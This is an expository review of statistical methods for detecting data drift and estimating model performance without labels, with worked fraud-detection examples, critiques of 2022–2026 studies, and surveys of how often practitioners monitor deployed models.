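Testing more features produces more false alarms. When nothing has changed, a test at the 5% significance level still raises a false alarm in one of every 20 comparisons on average, so a team that tests 200 features every day will get about ten false alarms a day. If one feature does change and the test detects it, only one of that day's roughly eleven alarms is real. Engineers who receive this many false alarms every day may soon stop reading the alerts.

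The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 200 features, a p-value must fall below 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025 to raise an alarm. This keeps the chance of any false alarm on a given day to at most 5%, or about one day every three weeks.

Correcting for multiple tests slows detection. In the shop example, the shift in order sizes reaches the 5% level with about 86 orders but would need about 237 to pass the corrected threshold. Less strict corrections exist, but they usually require assumptions about how the tests depend on each other. A team can also run fewer tests, for instance by leaving out features that hardly affect the model or by testing several features together.

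### Testing several features together

Testing each feature separately misses changes in how features combine. In the previous section's example, a shop received equal numbers of phone and computer orders, and half of all orders went abroad in both June and July. In June this was half of the phone orders and half of the computer orders, but in July it was all of the phone orders and none of the computer orders.

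Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records instead. It needs a kernel, a formula for how similar two records are, and usually takes exp(−distance² / σ), where σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Then

MMD² = average similarity within the reference data + average similarity within the current data − 2 × average similarity between the two

If the two samples come from the same distribution, records are as similar across the samples as within them, and the result is close to 0. A simpler kernel is enough for the June and July orders. It gives a similarity of 1 if two orders match in both device and destination, and 0 otherwise. Two random June orders match 25% of the time, two random July orders match 50% of the time, and a random June order matches a random July order 25% of the time. MMD² is therefore 0.25 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.25.

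To judge whether such a value could be due to chance, software mixes the records from both periods, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the value. It repeats this hundreds of times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a value at least as large as the original.

MMD gives one figure for all features, so it does not identify which ones changed. A feature with a much wider range than the others, such as income in dollars next to age in years, can dominate the distances between records unless somebody rescales it. Comparing every pair of records also becomes very slow as the dataset grows, because ten times as many records make about a hundred times as many pairs.

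A team can also train a classifier to distinguish old records from new ones. The team labels reference records 0 and current records 1, trains the classifier on half of each, and measures its accuracy on the other half. If nothing has changed, the classifier can do no better than chance, which is about 50% accuracy with equal numbers of old and new records. For June and July, the best possible classifier would assign phone orders sent abroad and computer orders sent home to July, and everything else to June. It would correctly classify all the July orders and half of the June ones, for an accuracy of 75%. With 1,000 held-out orders, accuracy would rarely exceed 53% by chance.

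This method also shows which records look most typical of the new period, so an engineer can inspect them. But it works only if the classifier can learn the change. A simple logistic regression, which adds up a separate effect for each feature, would do no better than guessing on the June and July orders. A flexible classifier can detect differences that don't matter. If the records include a rising order number, for example, it can separate the periods perfectly even when customers behave exactly as before.

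### The "Failing Loudly" experiment

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared methods of detecting changes in data in *Failing Loudly*, and later studies use their comparison as a reference. They altered test images from two datasets, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, in ten ways. They added noise, rotated and enlarged images, removed examples of one class, made adversarial changes like those used in evasion attacks, and combined some of these. In most cases the change affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. They ran each detector on between 10 and 10,000 test images, using a 5% significance level, and repeated this with five random splits of the data.

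An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so most of the methods first reduced each image to a few numbers. One method used the ten class probabilities from a model already trained to recognise the images. The researchers ran a KS test on each probability and applied the Bonferroni correction.

| Method | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the recognition model's outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
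| KS tests on every pixel | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD after reduction by an untrained neural network | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier for old and new images | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

(The figures are the shares of simulated shifts that each method detected.)

The best method overall uses the classifier's outputs, so it was also one of the easiest to apply, since any team with a classifier already has them. It suits label shift, which normally changes a model's outputs. In the first section's fraud example, the share of flagged cases fell from 13.5% to 6.7%. With 1,000 cases in each period, chance would produce a difference this large less than once in a million comparisons. Rabanser and colleagues found that the method also worked well for many other kinds of shift.

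Small changes were hard to detect with any method. Even the method that used the recognition model's outputs detected only 14% of small shifts with 100 images and 54% with 10,000, compared with 82% and 100% of large shifts. For a team with 100 cases a day, the absence of an alert therefore does not prove that the data is unchanged.

The researchers also tested MNIST's original split into training and test images, which was supposed to be random, and found a difference. Sixes lean slightly further to the right in the training set. The p-value was about 0.0000000003, yet the difference did not appear to harm the model, which makes it the study's clearest real example of a change that is statistically significant but unimportant.

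Separate KS tests did about as well as MMD, which surprised the researchers. This result may not hold for a shop's data, because most of the simulated shifts changed individual pixels or class frequencies, and few if any changed only how features combine. The experiment also tested each batch once, whereas a company tests every day, and its customers' behaviour on one day is related to their behaviour on the next.

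### Comparisons from 2026

Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (*Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, 2026) repeated part of this experiment, and their detection rates differed from the originals by three to five percentage points on average. They then tested artificial data streams with pure concept drift, in which the distribution of inputs stayed fixed. Binned measures such as the PSI, applied to one feature at a time, failed to detect the drift in four of five families of streams and detected it in the fifth only because of a flaw in the data. MMD detected it in all five, but only after they added the correct answers to the data as a column.

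Pure concept drift changes the correct answers for given inputs without changing the distribution of inputs, so no test on the inputs can detect it. Testing the model's outputs does not help either, because a fixed model gives the same outputs for the same inputs. The drift can be detected only once at least some correct answers arrive, which matters a great deal for a fraud team whose labels arrive weeks late.

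Most of the researchers work for Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer, and their main experiment used 137.5 million rows from its recommendation system. The table had no correct answers, so they created an artificial label based on how similar products looked. To simulate a change, they partly replaced it with a label based on how similar the products' descriptions were. They compared 50 successive blocks of about 2.75 million rows with a fixed reference sample. When the change was strong, a faster version of MMD, which approximates the kernel instead of comparing every pair, raised an alarm in 80.4% of the changed blocks and 3.2% of the unchanged ones. The method detected nothing when the change altered fewer than 0.6% of the labels.

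KS tests on each feature raised an alarm in every block, including the unchanged ones. The researchers attribute this to two columns of identification numbers, whose values differed between the first rows of the reference table and the first rows of each block. The gap on these columns was about 0.20, while the real change produced a gap of only about 0.06. Removing the columns or sampling both periods in the same way might have solved the problem, but the researchers tested neither. Ordinary MMD, run on small samples, also raised an alarm in 98.4% of the unchanged blocks, so the choice of rows may matter as much as the choice of test.

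These results come from a single run for each type of change on one company's table. The researchers also set the alarm threshold for the faster MMD using 29 unchanged blocks, then included some of those blocks when measuring its false-alarm rate, so the 3.2% figure may be slightly too low.

*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) is mainly about false alarms. Singh took about 30,000 records from Adult Income, a public dataset with 14 features, and simulated 30 days of monitoring with random batches from the same data, so every alarm was false.

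| Records per day | Days with a PSI alarm | Days with a KS alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 300 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

(Averages of five simulations of 30 days, with a PSI limit of 0.2.)

With ten bins and 50 records, each bin holds only about five records, so its share of the records varies a good deal by chance. Singh recommends using the PSI only with more than about 200 records. That number is probably specific to this setup, because it depends on the bins, the limit and the number of features.

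Singh also concludes that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but in the detailed results the corrected and uncorrected versions of each test have identical false-alarm counts at every batch size. The paper also gives the corrected threshold as about 0.007, although 0.05 divided by 14 features is about 0.0036. The correction has no clear purpose for MMD, which tests all the features at once. The arithmetic in favour of correcting for many tests is still sound, but this experiment adds no evidence for it.

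When Singh gradually shifted the age feature by up to 20 years, the KS test detected up to 90% of the affected days and MMD almost none. A change in one of 14 features is ideal for a test that examines each feature separately, and Singh used MMD's default settings, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the Trendyol result. Neither study shows that one test is best for all data. A team could compare the tests on its own records by adding artificial changes of the kind it fears and counting how many each test detects.

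### Which past to compare with

Comparing new data with a fixed reference, usually the training data, shows how far the data have moved since training. Using a moving reference instead, such as the previous month, shows recent changes but can miss a slow one. Suppose the share of orders from phones rises by two percentage points a month, from 50% to 74% over a year. The population stability index (PSI) between consecutive months never exceeds about 0.002, but between the first month and the last it reaches 0.25, the usual threshold for a substantial change.

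After a permanent change in the data, a fixed reference can trigger the same alarm every day until somebody retrains the model or accepts the change and updates the reference. It makes sense to use both a fixed and a moving reference, because the moving one shows when a sudden change happened and the fixed one reveals gradual change.

Seasons complicate either choice. If a travel site uses July as its reference, the test will find large differences in January even if this January is like every other. Comparing January with the previous January avoids this, but the team must keep data for at least a year, which privacy rules may make difficult. Shorter cycles cause the same problem, because orders may differ between Sunday and Monday or between morning and evening.

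Pullu and colleagues came across this problem by accident when one block of Trendyol's data caused a spike in every test before they had introduced any change. The fast MMD statistic rose to about 20 times its usual level. They attribute the spike to natural variation, because the block crossed into daytime traffic hours. Singh's simulation could not include such effects, since its daily batches were random samples from one dataset. Real false-alarm rates are therefore likely to be higher than those in the table.

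### Using knowledge of the system

A team cannot tell from a statistical test why the data changed, as in the first section's example of the drop in younger users' page visits. Leest and colleagues argue that a team should record what it knows about its business and software, and consult those records when an alarm goes off. In their example, an engineer could look up when the page-visit data were last updated and whether the pipeline had logged errors, then check the dates of marketing campaigns and competitors' sales.

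They recommend drawing two maps. The first covers the world that the data describe, including which groups of customers matter most, what probably causes customers to leave, and external events such as public holidays. If the monitoring software has the holiday calendar, it can treat a drop in activity on a holiday as expected. The second map covers the technology, including which tables feed each feature, how old the model is and which teams plan to change something. In the fraud example from the previous section, an automatic message about a change to a source table might have alerted the model's owners before the corrected device scores reached the model.

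Many companies already use such knowledge, but not systematically. Engineers write rules, such as an alert when the share of premium accounts changes by more than 10%, but record the reasons only in chat messages or personal notes. When the engineer leaves, the next one may not know whether the 10% threshold came from years of experience or a guess.

The case for context is persuasive but largely untested. Leest and colleagues catalogue the kinds of knowledge that researchers have used, but do not measure how many false alarms each kind prevents. Their example of departing customers is invented. Only four of the 94 studies used notices of changes in data processing, although a silent format change is one of the three explanations in that example. Somebody also has to keep the maps up to date, because an old map could mislead an engineer.

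Knowing the context can also lead engineers to dismiss an alarm caused by a real fault. If someone changes a data format in the same week as a marketing campaign, an engineer who knows only about the campaign may blame it for the alarm. The engineer can check whether the shift fades after the campaign ends, as a campaign's effect should. A format change will distort the data until somebody repairs the pipeline.

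## How can a team tell whether a change hurts the model?

To be sure that a change has hurt the model, a team has to compare the model's predictions with the correct labels. If labels arrive soon after each prediction, software can monitor the error rate directly. If they arrive months later, the team has to estimate the error rate from unlabelled data, and every method of estimating it assumes something about what has changed. Different assumptions can lead to very different estimates from the same data, but the team can often find out which assumptions are wrong by labelling a small number of well-chosen examples.

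### When labels arrive quickly

The Drift Detection Method (DDM) monitors a model's error rate. Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced it in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004), and *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) still counts it among the field's most foundational benchmarks. DDM assumes that the correct answer arrives after each decision. After i cases, it calculates the error rate so far, p, and its standard deviation, which measures how much p varies by chance:

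s = √(p(1 − p) / i)

DDM stores p_min and s_min, the values of p and s when p + s was lowest. It gives a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2 s_min, and declares drift at p_min + 3 s_min. It then trains a new model on the cases that have arrived since the warning. If the error rate falls again before p + s reaches the drift limit, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm.

Suppose the fraud classifier has made 55 errors in its first 1,000 cases, an error rate of 5.5%. The standard deviation is about 0.7 percentage points, so the warning limit is 6.9% and the drift limit is 7.7%. If the error rate on new cases then doubles to 11%, DDM will typically warn after about 150 more cases and declare drift after about 370. If the classifier had already handled 10,000 cases, DDM would need about 900 more to declare drift, because it averages the new errors with a longer history. *From Concept Drift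 to Model Degradation* (2022), an overview of such detectors, describes a later version, RDDM, that reduces this loss of sensitivity.

Gama and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial datasets in which they knew when the correct answers had changed. On one of them, DDM reduced a neural network's final error rate from 35.1% to 0.2%. On four of the eight, DDM did not improve a perceptron, a much simpler model. The researchers also tested DDM on predictions of price changes in the New South Wales electricity market. For the last day of the data, a decision tree had an error rate of 18.7% when trained on all earlier data, 12.5% when trained on only the last year, and 10.4% with DDM. Discarding old data would therefore have achieved most of the improvement without a detector. For the last week, though, training on only one year was slightly worse than training on everything, but DDM still helped.

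*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) proposes ADWIN, a method that keeps a window of recent results and adjusts its length. If the average error in the older part of the window differs from that in the newer part by more than chance would explain, ADWIN drops the older results. Users therefore don't have to guess in advance how quickly the data will change. The paper also proves limits on how often ADWIN raises false alarms and misses real changes.

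Both detectors can miss harm that doesn't affect the measure they monitor. In the first section's example of label shift, accuracy rose slightly while precision fell sharply, so DDM would have raised no alarm. A team that cares about investigators' time could apply DDM's rule to the share of flagged cases that turn out to be honest.

### When labels arrive late

In many fields, teams don't learn the correct answer for months or years. The table gives typical delays from two preprints, *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) for the first two rows and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) for the others.

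| Field | Time until the correct answer is known |
|---|---|
| Fraud | 30 to 180 days |
| Consumer credit | 12 to 36 months |
| Insurance claims | Months to years |
| Clinical prediction | Sometimes years |

The delays for fraud are much longer than the week to ten days in which one real system blocked most compromised cards, as the first section described. A bank may block a card long before a shop receives formal notice of the fraud. Tax and colleagues point out that card issuers set a deadline for chargebacks, the payment reversals that cardholders request, so the delay at least has an upper limit.

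*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) illustrates the effect of delayed labels with a model that predicts whether patients will seek mental health treatment. In a 20-step simulation, a detector was set to raise an alarm if precision fell by more than 5%. When labels arrived a week (4 steps) late, the alarms came several steps late. When labels arrived a month or a year late, the detector never raised an alarm. This result follows largely from the design, because a month was 18 steps and a year was 219, so almost none of the relevant labels arrived before the simulation ended. It still shows that a detector can work as intended and be useless for urgent decisions.

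Labels that never arrive for certain cases are a bigger problem than late labels. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), delay makes an estimate out of date but does not otherwise bias it, as long as neither the delay nor the choice of labelled cases depends on the model's decision or the correct answer. A lender breaks this condition whenever it rejects an applicant, because it never learns whether they would have repaid. If its model starts to reject applicants who would have repaid, the default rate among accepted ones will not show the mistake.

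Fraud teams get early labels from investigators, mostly for flagged cases, and later ones from customers who report frauds the system missed. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) found that the best strategy was to train a separate classifier on each source and combine their outputs. It makes sense to separate the sources for monitoring too, because teams can use the investigators' findings to measure precision within days but learn little from them about missed frauds.

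### Three ways to estimate performance without labels

Importance weighting uses old labelled cases and gives more weight to the kinds that have become more common. The weight of a case with features x is

w(x) = P_current(x) / P_reference(x)

and the estimated accuracy is the weighted share of reference cases that the model judged correctly. Suppose 90% of purchases used to be domestic and 10% foreign, and the fraud classifier judged 95% of the domestic ones and 90% of the foreign ones correctly, for an overall accuracy of 94.5%. In summer, foreign purchases rise to 40%. Each domestic purchase in the reference data then gets a weight of 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67, and each foreign one a weight of 0.4 / 0.1 = 4. The new estimate is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 90% = 93%.

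This method assumes covariate shift, so a purchase with given features must be as likely to be fraudulent as before. Every kind of purchase that occurs now must also occur in the reference data, because weighting can't make up for a missing kind. If a kind is present but rare, the estimate depends heavily on a few cases. In a reference sample of 1,000 purchases, the 100 foreign ones would carry 40% of the total weight.

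Black-box shift estimation, which Lipton and colleagues proposed in their paper on label shift, works backwards from the model's answers to the frequency of each correct answer. In the first section's example, the fraud classifier flags a share 0.90π + 0.05(1 − π) of all cases, where π is the fraud rate. The team sees that this share is now 6.7% and solves for π:

π = (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02

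Fraud therefore makes up 2% of cases, and accuracy is 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.98, or about 95%. When there are more than two possible answers, the team solves a set of such equations using the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each answer for each correct answer.

The method mainly assumes label shift, meaning that the inputs typical of fraud and of honest purchases have not changed. The training data must also contain every label that occurs now. The equations must have a unique solution, so the model can be inaccurate, but it must flag fraudulent and honest purchases at different rates. Otherwise the formula divides by zero.

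Even if these assumptions hold, the estimate can be imprecise. With 1,000 current cases, chance alone could put the estimated fraud rate between about 0.2% and 3.8%. With 100,000 cases, the range narrows to between about 1.8% and 2.2%. Errors in the old rates can also distort the estimate. If the classifier flags 6% of honest cases instead of 5%, the same flagged share implies a fraud rate of only 0.8%.

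Confidence-based methods estimate a model's accuracy from the probability it gives to each chosen answer. The simplest method averages these probabilities. This works if the model is calibrated on the new data, meaning that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, NannyML's tool, the main open-source one of this kind in industry, also relies on calibration and typically overestimates performance when the relation between inputs and correct answers changes.

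*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC). ATC uses labelled reference data to set a confidence threshold so that the share of cases below it equals the model's error rate. If the fraud classifier is wrong on 5.5% of reference cases, and 5.5% of reference cases have a confidence below 0.70, the threshold is 0.70, even if the classifier judged some of the cases below it correctly. If 12% of this week's cases fall below 0.70, the estimated accuracy is 88%. ATC assumes that the share of cases below the threshold still matches the error rate on the new data.

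Garg and colleagues tested ATC mostly on images. On new versions of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, its estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. On a set of photographs of living things, ATC was off by 4.2 points when the new pictures showed familiar subtypes of each category (average confidence was off by 10.5), and by 11.4 points when they showed subtypes absent from the training data (average confidence was off by 26.1). ATC is therefore clearly better than average confidence, but it is least reliable when the data contain something new, which is often when a team most needs an estimate.

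### One flagged share, three explanations

The flagged share of 6.7% could mean that fraud has fallen to 2%, or that fraud is still at 10% and the classifier catches only 22% of it. In the second case, the classifier would flag 22 of the 100 frauds and 45 of the 900 honest purchases in every 1,000 cases, which again makes 67.

Importance weighting gives a third answer if the team uses the flag as the only input. It then assumes that the fraud rate is still 67% among flagged cases and about 1.2% among unflagged cases.

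| Per 1,000 cases | Label shift: fraud is rarer | Covariate shift: flags mean what they used to | Concept drift: frauds look different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases flagged | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| Frauds caught | 18 | 45 | 22 |
| Honest cases wrongly flagged | 49 | 22 | 45 |
| Frauds missed | 2 | 11 | 78 |
| Accuracy | 94.9% | 96.7% | 87.7% |
| Fraud among flagged cases | 27% | 67% | 33% |
| Fraud among unflagged cases | 0.2% | 1.2% | 8.4% |

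Looking at the purchases themselves, and not just the flagged share, may not separate the first explanation from the last. Suppose that of the 100 frauds in the last column, 20 resemble earlier frauds and 80 look exactly like honest purchases. The classifier flags 90% of the first group and 5% of the second, or 18 + 4 = 22 frauds. The team would see 20 purchases that look like the old frauds and 980 that look honest, which is also what it would see if fraud had fallen to 2%. The features, the flags and the model's confidence would have the same distribution in both cases. Any method that uses only these data must therefore give the same estimate of accuracy for both, although the true accuracies differ by about 7 percentage points.

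Lipton and colleagues suggest a way to check for label shift, but it would not help here. The team would reweight its reference data to contain 2% fraud and compare the result with current purchases. If the two differ by more than chance would explain, the label shift assumption is wrong. In this example, the two match under both explanations.

Garg and colleagues prove that when nothing is known about a classifier, its accuracy on new data can be worked out only if the available information and assumptions determine P(Y|X), the probability that each answer is correct given the inputs. The covariate shift and label shift assumptions determine it differently, so a method that is right under one will generally be wrong under the other. More unlabelled data makes an estimate more precise, but it cannot show which assumption is true.

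### What a small labelled sample adds

A team can label a few well-chosen cases to distinguish explanations that can't be separated using even thousands of unlabelled cases. A random sample of 100 unflagged purchases would contain about eight frauds if frauds now look different, and usually none if fraud has become rarer. Under these two explanations, 33% or 27% of flagged purchases would be fraudulent, and the team would need to check several hundred to tell the rates apart reliably. Flagged purchases are more useful for testing the covariate-shift explanation. Of 50, about 33 would be fraudulent if flags were as reliable as before, compared with 13 to 16 under the other explanations.

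Fraud teams tend to check flagged transactions, which are less informative than unflagged ones. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, note that investigators promptly check only a small set of transactions and concentrate on flagged ones. Checking 100 purchases that look honest is the quickest way to learn that the classifier has started to miss most fraud, though it may seem wasteful because it finds no fraud in a good week.

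A sample of 100 is still too small to measure precisely how much fraud the model misses. If it contained eight frauds, the true share of fraud among unflagged purchases could be from about 4% to 15%. The team would know it had a serious problem and could check more cases to get a more precise estimate.

### Testing the effect of faults

The methods above assume that the world has changed and the data pipeline still works. In practice, the world can change and the pipeline can break at the same time. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, October 2026) addresses this problem. It examines how well a model is performing now and how much its performance would improve if engineers repaired a particular fault.

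The researchers first show how assuming the wrong cause can mislead a team, using a model that predicts which users of a music streaming service will cancel. Users who listen less are more likely to cancel. If a faulty table join replaces some users' activity with zero, the data look much as if those users had stopped listening, but their risk of cancelling hasn't changed. Importance weighting treats them like users who really were inactive, so it gives too much weight to people with a high risk of cancelling.

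Another method, optimal transport, assumes the opposite, that only the recorded features have changed. It matches new records with similar labelled ones and gives them the same labels. The table shows the average error of each method in estimating the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What changed | Assume no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
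|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate when its assumption held, but worse than doing nothing when it did not. When both changes happened together, assuming that the F1 score had not changed worked best of the three.

The proposed method recreates both kinds of change in labelled reference data. Suppose a fault removes age from 60% of current records, and the pipeline fills the gaps with a default age of 33. The team deletes the ages from a random 60% of its reference records and fills the gaps with 33 too. It then uses importance weighting to match the current mix of users, using only features the fault has not affected, such as country and listening activity. Finally, it runs the model on the altered records and compares the predictions with the known labels to estimate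 current performance.

To estimate the benefit of repairing a fault, the team reruns the test without that fault but keeps the other faults and the current mix of users. The difference between the two results is the expected gain. The paper gives procedures for six kinds of fault: missing values, failed joins, out-of-date summaries, delayed event data, changed conversions between source data and features, and partial software updates. To recreate these faults, a team needs records such as whether a join succeeded or when a feature was last updated.

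Leest and colleagues tested the method on 12 public datasets from the TableShift benchmark and on three larger cases: the streaming service, trip durations and loan defaults. The data were real and already contained differences between groups or periods, but the researchers added the faults themselves. The next table gives the average error, in percentage points, when the fault was missing data.

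| Data and measure | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TableShift, accuracy | 3.4 | 2.6 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| TableShift, F1 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 2.6 |
| Streaming, accuracy | 13.5 | 4.9 | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| Streaming, F1 | 11.2 | 9.9 | 15.7 | 6.8 |
| Loans, accuracy | 6.7 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Loans, F1 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 3.4 |

The combined method was usually the most accurate, but assuming that nothing had changed was slightly more accurate for the F1 score on loans. An average error of almost 7 points on the streaming service's F1 score is also large enough to mislead a team about a moderate decline.

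Estimates of repair gains had smaller errors, but the gains were small too. For missing data in the streaming case, repairing the fault changed the F1 score by 3.3 points on average, and the estimate was off by 1.6 points. Such estimates are probably accurate enough to rank repairs with very different effects, but not repairs with similar effects. Recreating the fault without adjusting for the current users raised the error to 2.4 points.

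The researchers then followed the streaming model for 12 weeks with five added faults and a 37-day wait for labels. The size of a fault turned out to be a poor guide to which repair should come first. In week 6, the join that supplied user profiles failed for many records, but repairing it would have brought little benefit, and a changed payment table mattered more. In week 9, the method correctly identified fixing the units of money as the best repair, though it underestimated the gain. Without the adjustment for current users, it would have predicted slight harm from the same repair. In week 12, updating the old activity data would have lowered the F1 score, because the loss of recall outweighed the gain in precision.

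The researchers tested the method under favourable conditions. They knew which faults they had added and had the records needed to recreate them, while a company might misidentify a fault or lack those records. In tests with four simultaneous faults, errors grew as the team knew about fewer of them, but with one known fault the method still estimated current performance better than importance weighting. The researchers did not test misidentified faults, and their pipelines were simpler than many in industry.

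The method also assumes that, among users with the same unaffected features, the other features and the outcomes follow the same pattern as before. In week 8 of the streaming case, the cancellation rate nearly doubled from the previous week and the model's performance dropped sharply, but the method missed the drop. Leest and colleagues do not know the cause, though it was not one of the added faults. With labels 37 days behind, the team would have found out only after the 12 weeks had ended. Checking a small sample would not have been quicker, because nobody could yet know which users were going to cancel.

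## How much monitoring is done, and what hinders it?

Most practitioners monitor at least some of their models, but many models in production probably run without any monitoring. People who monitor complain mostly about the work involved, such as setting up tools, choosing alert thresholds and sorting through alerts that don't matter. We know much less about why others don't monitor, and few published studies have tested whether monitoring works in live use.

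### Two surveys that count different things

According to *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues, 2024), companies monitor less than 40% of their models in production. The figure comes from a survey that ran from January to April 2022. Of the 276 people who responded, only the 188 who completed the survey, from 25 countries, were included in the analysis.

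*ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring* (Zimelewicz, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on the same survey, gives the wording of the question, which asked respondents what percentage of the projects deployed into production had their models "actually being monitored", based on their own experience. The average answer from 160 respondents was 38.7%.

| Estimated share of deployed projects with monitoring | Respondents |
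|---|---|
| Under 20% | 33% |
| 20% to 40% | 21% |
| 40% to 60% | 19% |
| 60% to 80% | 8% |
| 80% to 100% | 19% |

The survey relied on each respondent's estimate of a share of projects, not on a count of models. Each estimate counted equally, whether the respondent had worked on two projects or twenty. The average also describes few respondents well, since a third of them put the share below 20% and almost a fifth put it at 80% or more.

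The average is less precise than its reported 95% confidence interval of 38.50% to 38.83% suggests. Kalinowski and colleagues calculated this interval by drawing 1,000 random resamples from 160 rough estimates. Its width is what one would expect for the average of all 1,000 results, which becomes more precise with every extra resample, without any new answers. An interval for what another 160 respondents might say would be about 30 times as wide, or roughly 33% to 44%. The true average is probably below 40%, but the survey does not establish this.

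Monitoring seems much more common in the survey of 91 practitioners by Naveed and colleagues, where 77% of respondents said that they monitored their systems. But this is a percentage of people, not of models, so it could include respondents who monitor only one model out of ten.

The two results are compatible. If 77% of practitioners monitored half of their projects and the rest monitored none, 38.5% of all projects would have monitoring, which is almost exactly the average in the earlier survey. At least two thirds of the earlier survey's respondents must also have known of some monitored projects, since they put the share at 20% or more.

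We can't tell from these surveys whether monitoring has become more common, because they reached different people. Most respondents to the first, conducted in early 2022, came from countries where the researchers worked, including Brazil, Turkey and Germany, and data scientists were the largest group. Most respondents to the second, published in 2025, lived in other countries, and machine learning engineers and software developers were the largest groups. The second survey was also about monitoring, so it may have attracted people who already did it. Naveed and colleagues acknowledge this risk and tried to reduce it by recruiting people for their experience with machine learning in general.

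### What practitioners mean by monitoring

When Naveed and colleagues asked those who monitored how they did it, 47% used automated methods, 19% monitored manually, 9% relied on user feedback and 2% combined these methods. These figures total 77%, so they appear to be shares of all respondents, including those who did not monitor. If so, about 61% of those who monitored used automation.

If monitoring means continuous observation with alerts, only the automated and combined methods clearly qualify, and the share of practitioners who monitor falls from 77% to 49%. An engineer who checks a chart every Friday may find a serious fault, but perhaps not until six days after it began. User feedback is weaker still, because it depends on someone noticing the error and wanting to report it. A customer may complain the same day if a fraud classifier blocks an honest purchase, but a fraudster won't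 report a fraudulent purchase that the classifier allows.

Experience did not seem to affect the choice of method. Some junior practitioners had automated their monitoring, and some experienced ones still did it by hand.

It is also unclear how many teams check for drift. When Kalinowski and colleagues asked what respondents monitored, 63% chose inputs and outputs, 62% chose outputs and decisions, 28% chose information that helps interpret the model's answers, and 13% chose fairness. Drift was not a listed option, though a few people wrote it in under "others". A team that records its model's inputs has the data it needs to detect drift, but may never compare them with reference data.

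Respondents to the 2025 survey often used Prometheus, which collects measurements from running software, and Grafana, which displays them on dashboards. Many tracked model performance and drift with MLflow, a platform for managing machine learning projects. Others used dedicated drift detection tools, such as Evidently AI and Alibi Detect, or wrote their own scripts. These usually checked the data against a schema or compared distributions with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test or Jensen–Shannon divergence, both described earlier. Naveed and colleagues don't report how many people used each tool.

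Prometheus and Grafana can monitor any kind of software, which helps to explain their popularity. A company that already uses them to check whether its website is slow can add a model without buying anything new. They can also show the model's accuracy if engineers supply the correct answers, but response times and memory use are available immediately without them. A fraud classifier could therefore respond quickly and show no problems on its dashboard while missing most fraud.

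### The time needed to find and fix a fault

Naveed and colleagues also asked how long it took to identify and resolve a fault in production.

| Time to find and fix a fault | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Less than a day | 16% |
| 1 to 2 days | 44% |
| 3 to 5 days | 23% |
| One week | 4% |
| More than a week | 12% |

60% said they needed no more than two days, so about 40% needed three days or more. The researchers consider this a long time, because a faulty system can cost money and lose its users' trust in the meantime. But even two days is surprisingly fast for drift. Formal notices of fraud can take months to arrive, so a shop could not identify pure concept drift in two days unless it checked some purchases itself.

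The times are probably short because the question covered every kind of fault. Slow responses and infrastructure problems made up 39% of the faults that respondents described, and people tend to notice a crashed server at once. Respondents could also give times only for faults they had found, so a model that had been losing accuracy unnoticed for a year would not have lengthened the reported times.

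About 75% of respondents who monitored their models had encountered a fault, compared with a little under half of those who did not. (Naveed and colleagues describe one of the underlying figures, 58%, as a share of those who monitor, but the percentages add up only if it is a share of all respondents.) Monitoring may reveal faults that would otherwise go unnoticed, or a bad fault may persuade a team to start monitoring. Either way, a lack of known faults is weak evidence that an unmonitored model has none.

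### Obstacles reported by people who monitor

Naveed and colleagues sorted the obstacles that respondents described into four groups.

| Obstacle | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Operational overhead | 40% | Learning and adapting tools, false alarms, storage, computing and labelling costs |
| Set-up and configuration | 31% | Choosing measures and alert thresholds, coordinating with colleagues |
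| Integration | 21% | Sending data from the system to the monitoring tool |
| Data quality and availability | 8% | Missing correct answers, inconsistent data, privacy |

Only about 31 of the 91 respondents (34%) answered this question, which went only to those who monitored. Anyone who had given up because monitoring was too difficult, or whose manager had refused to pay for it, was not asked. The table is therefore better evidence of what makes monitoring unpleasant or expensive than of what prevents it.

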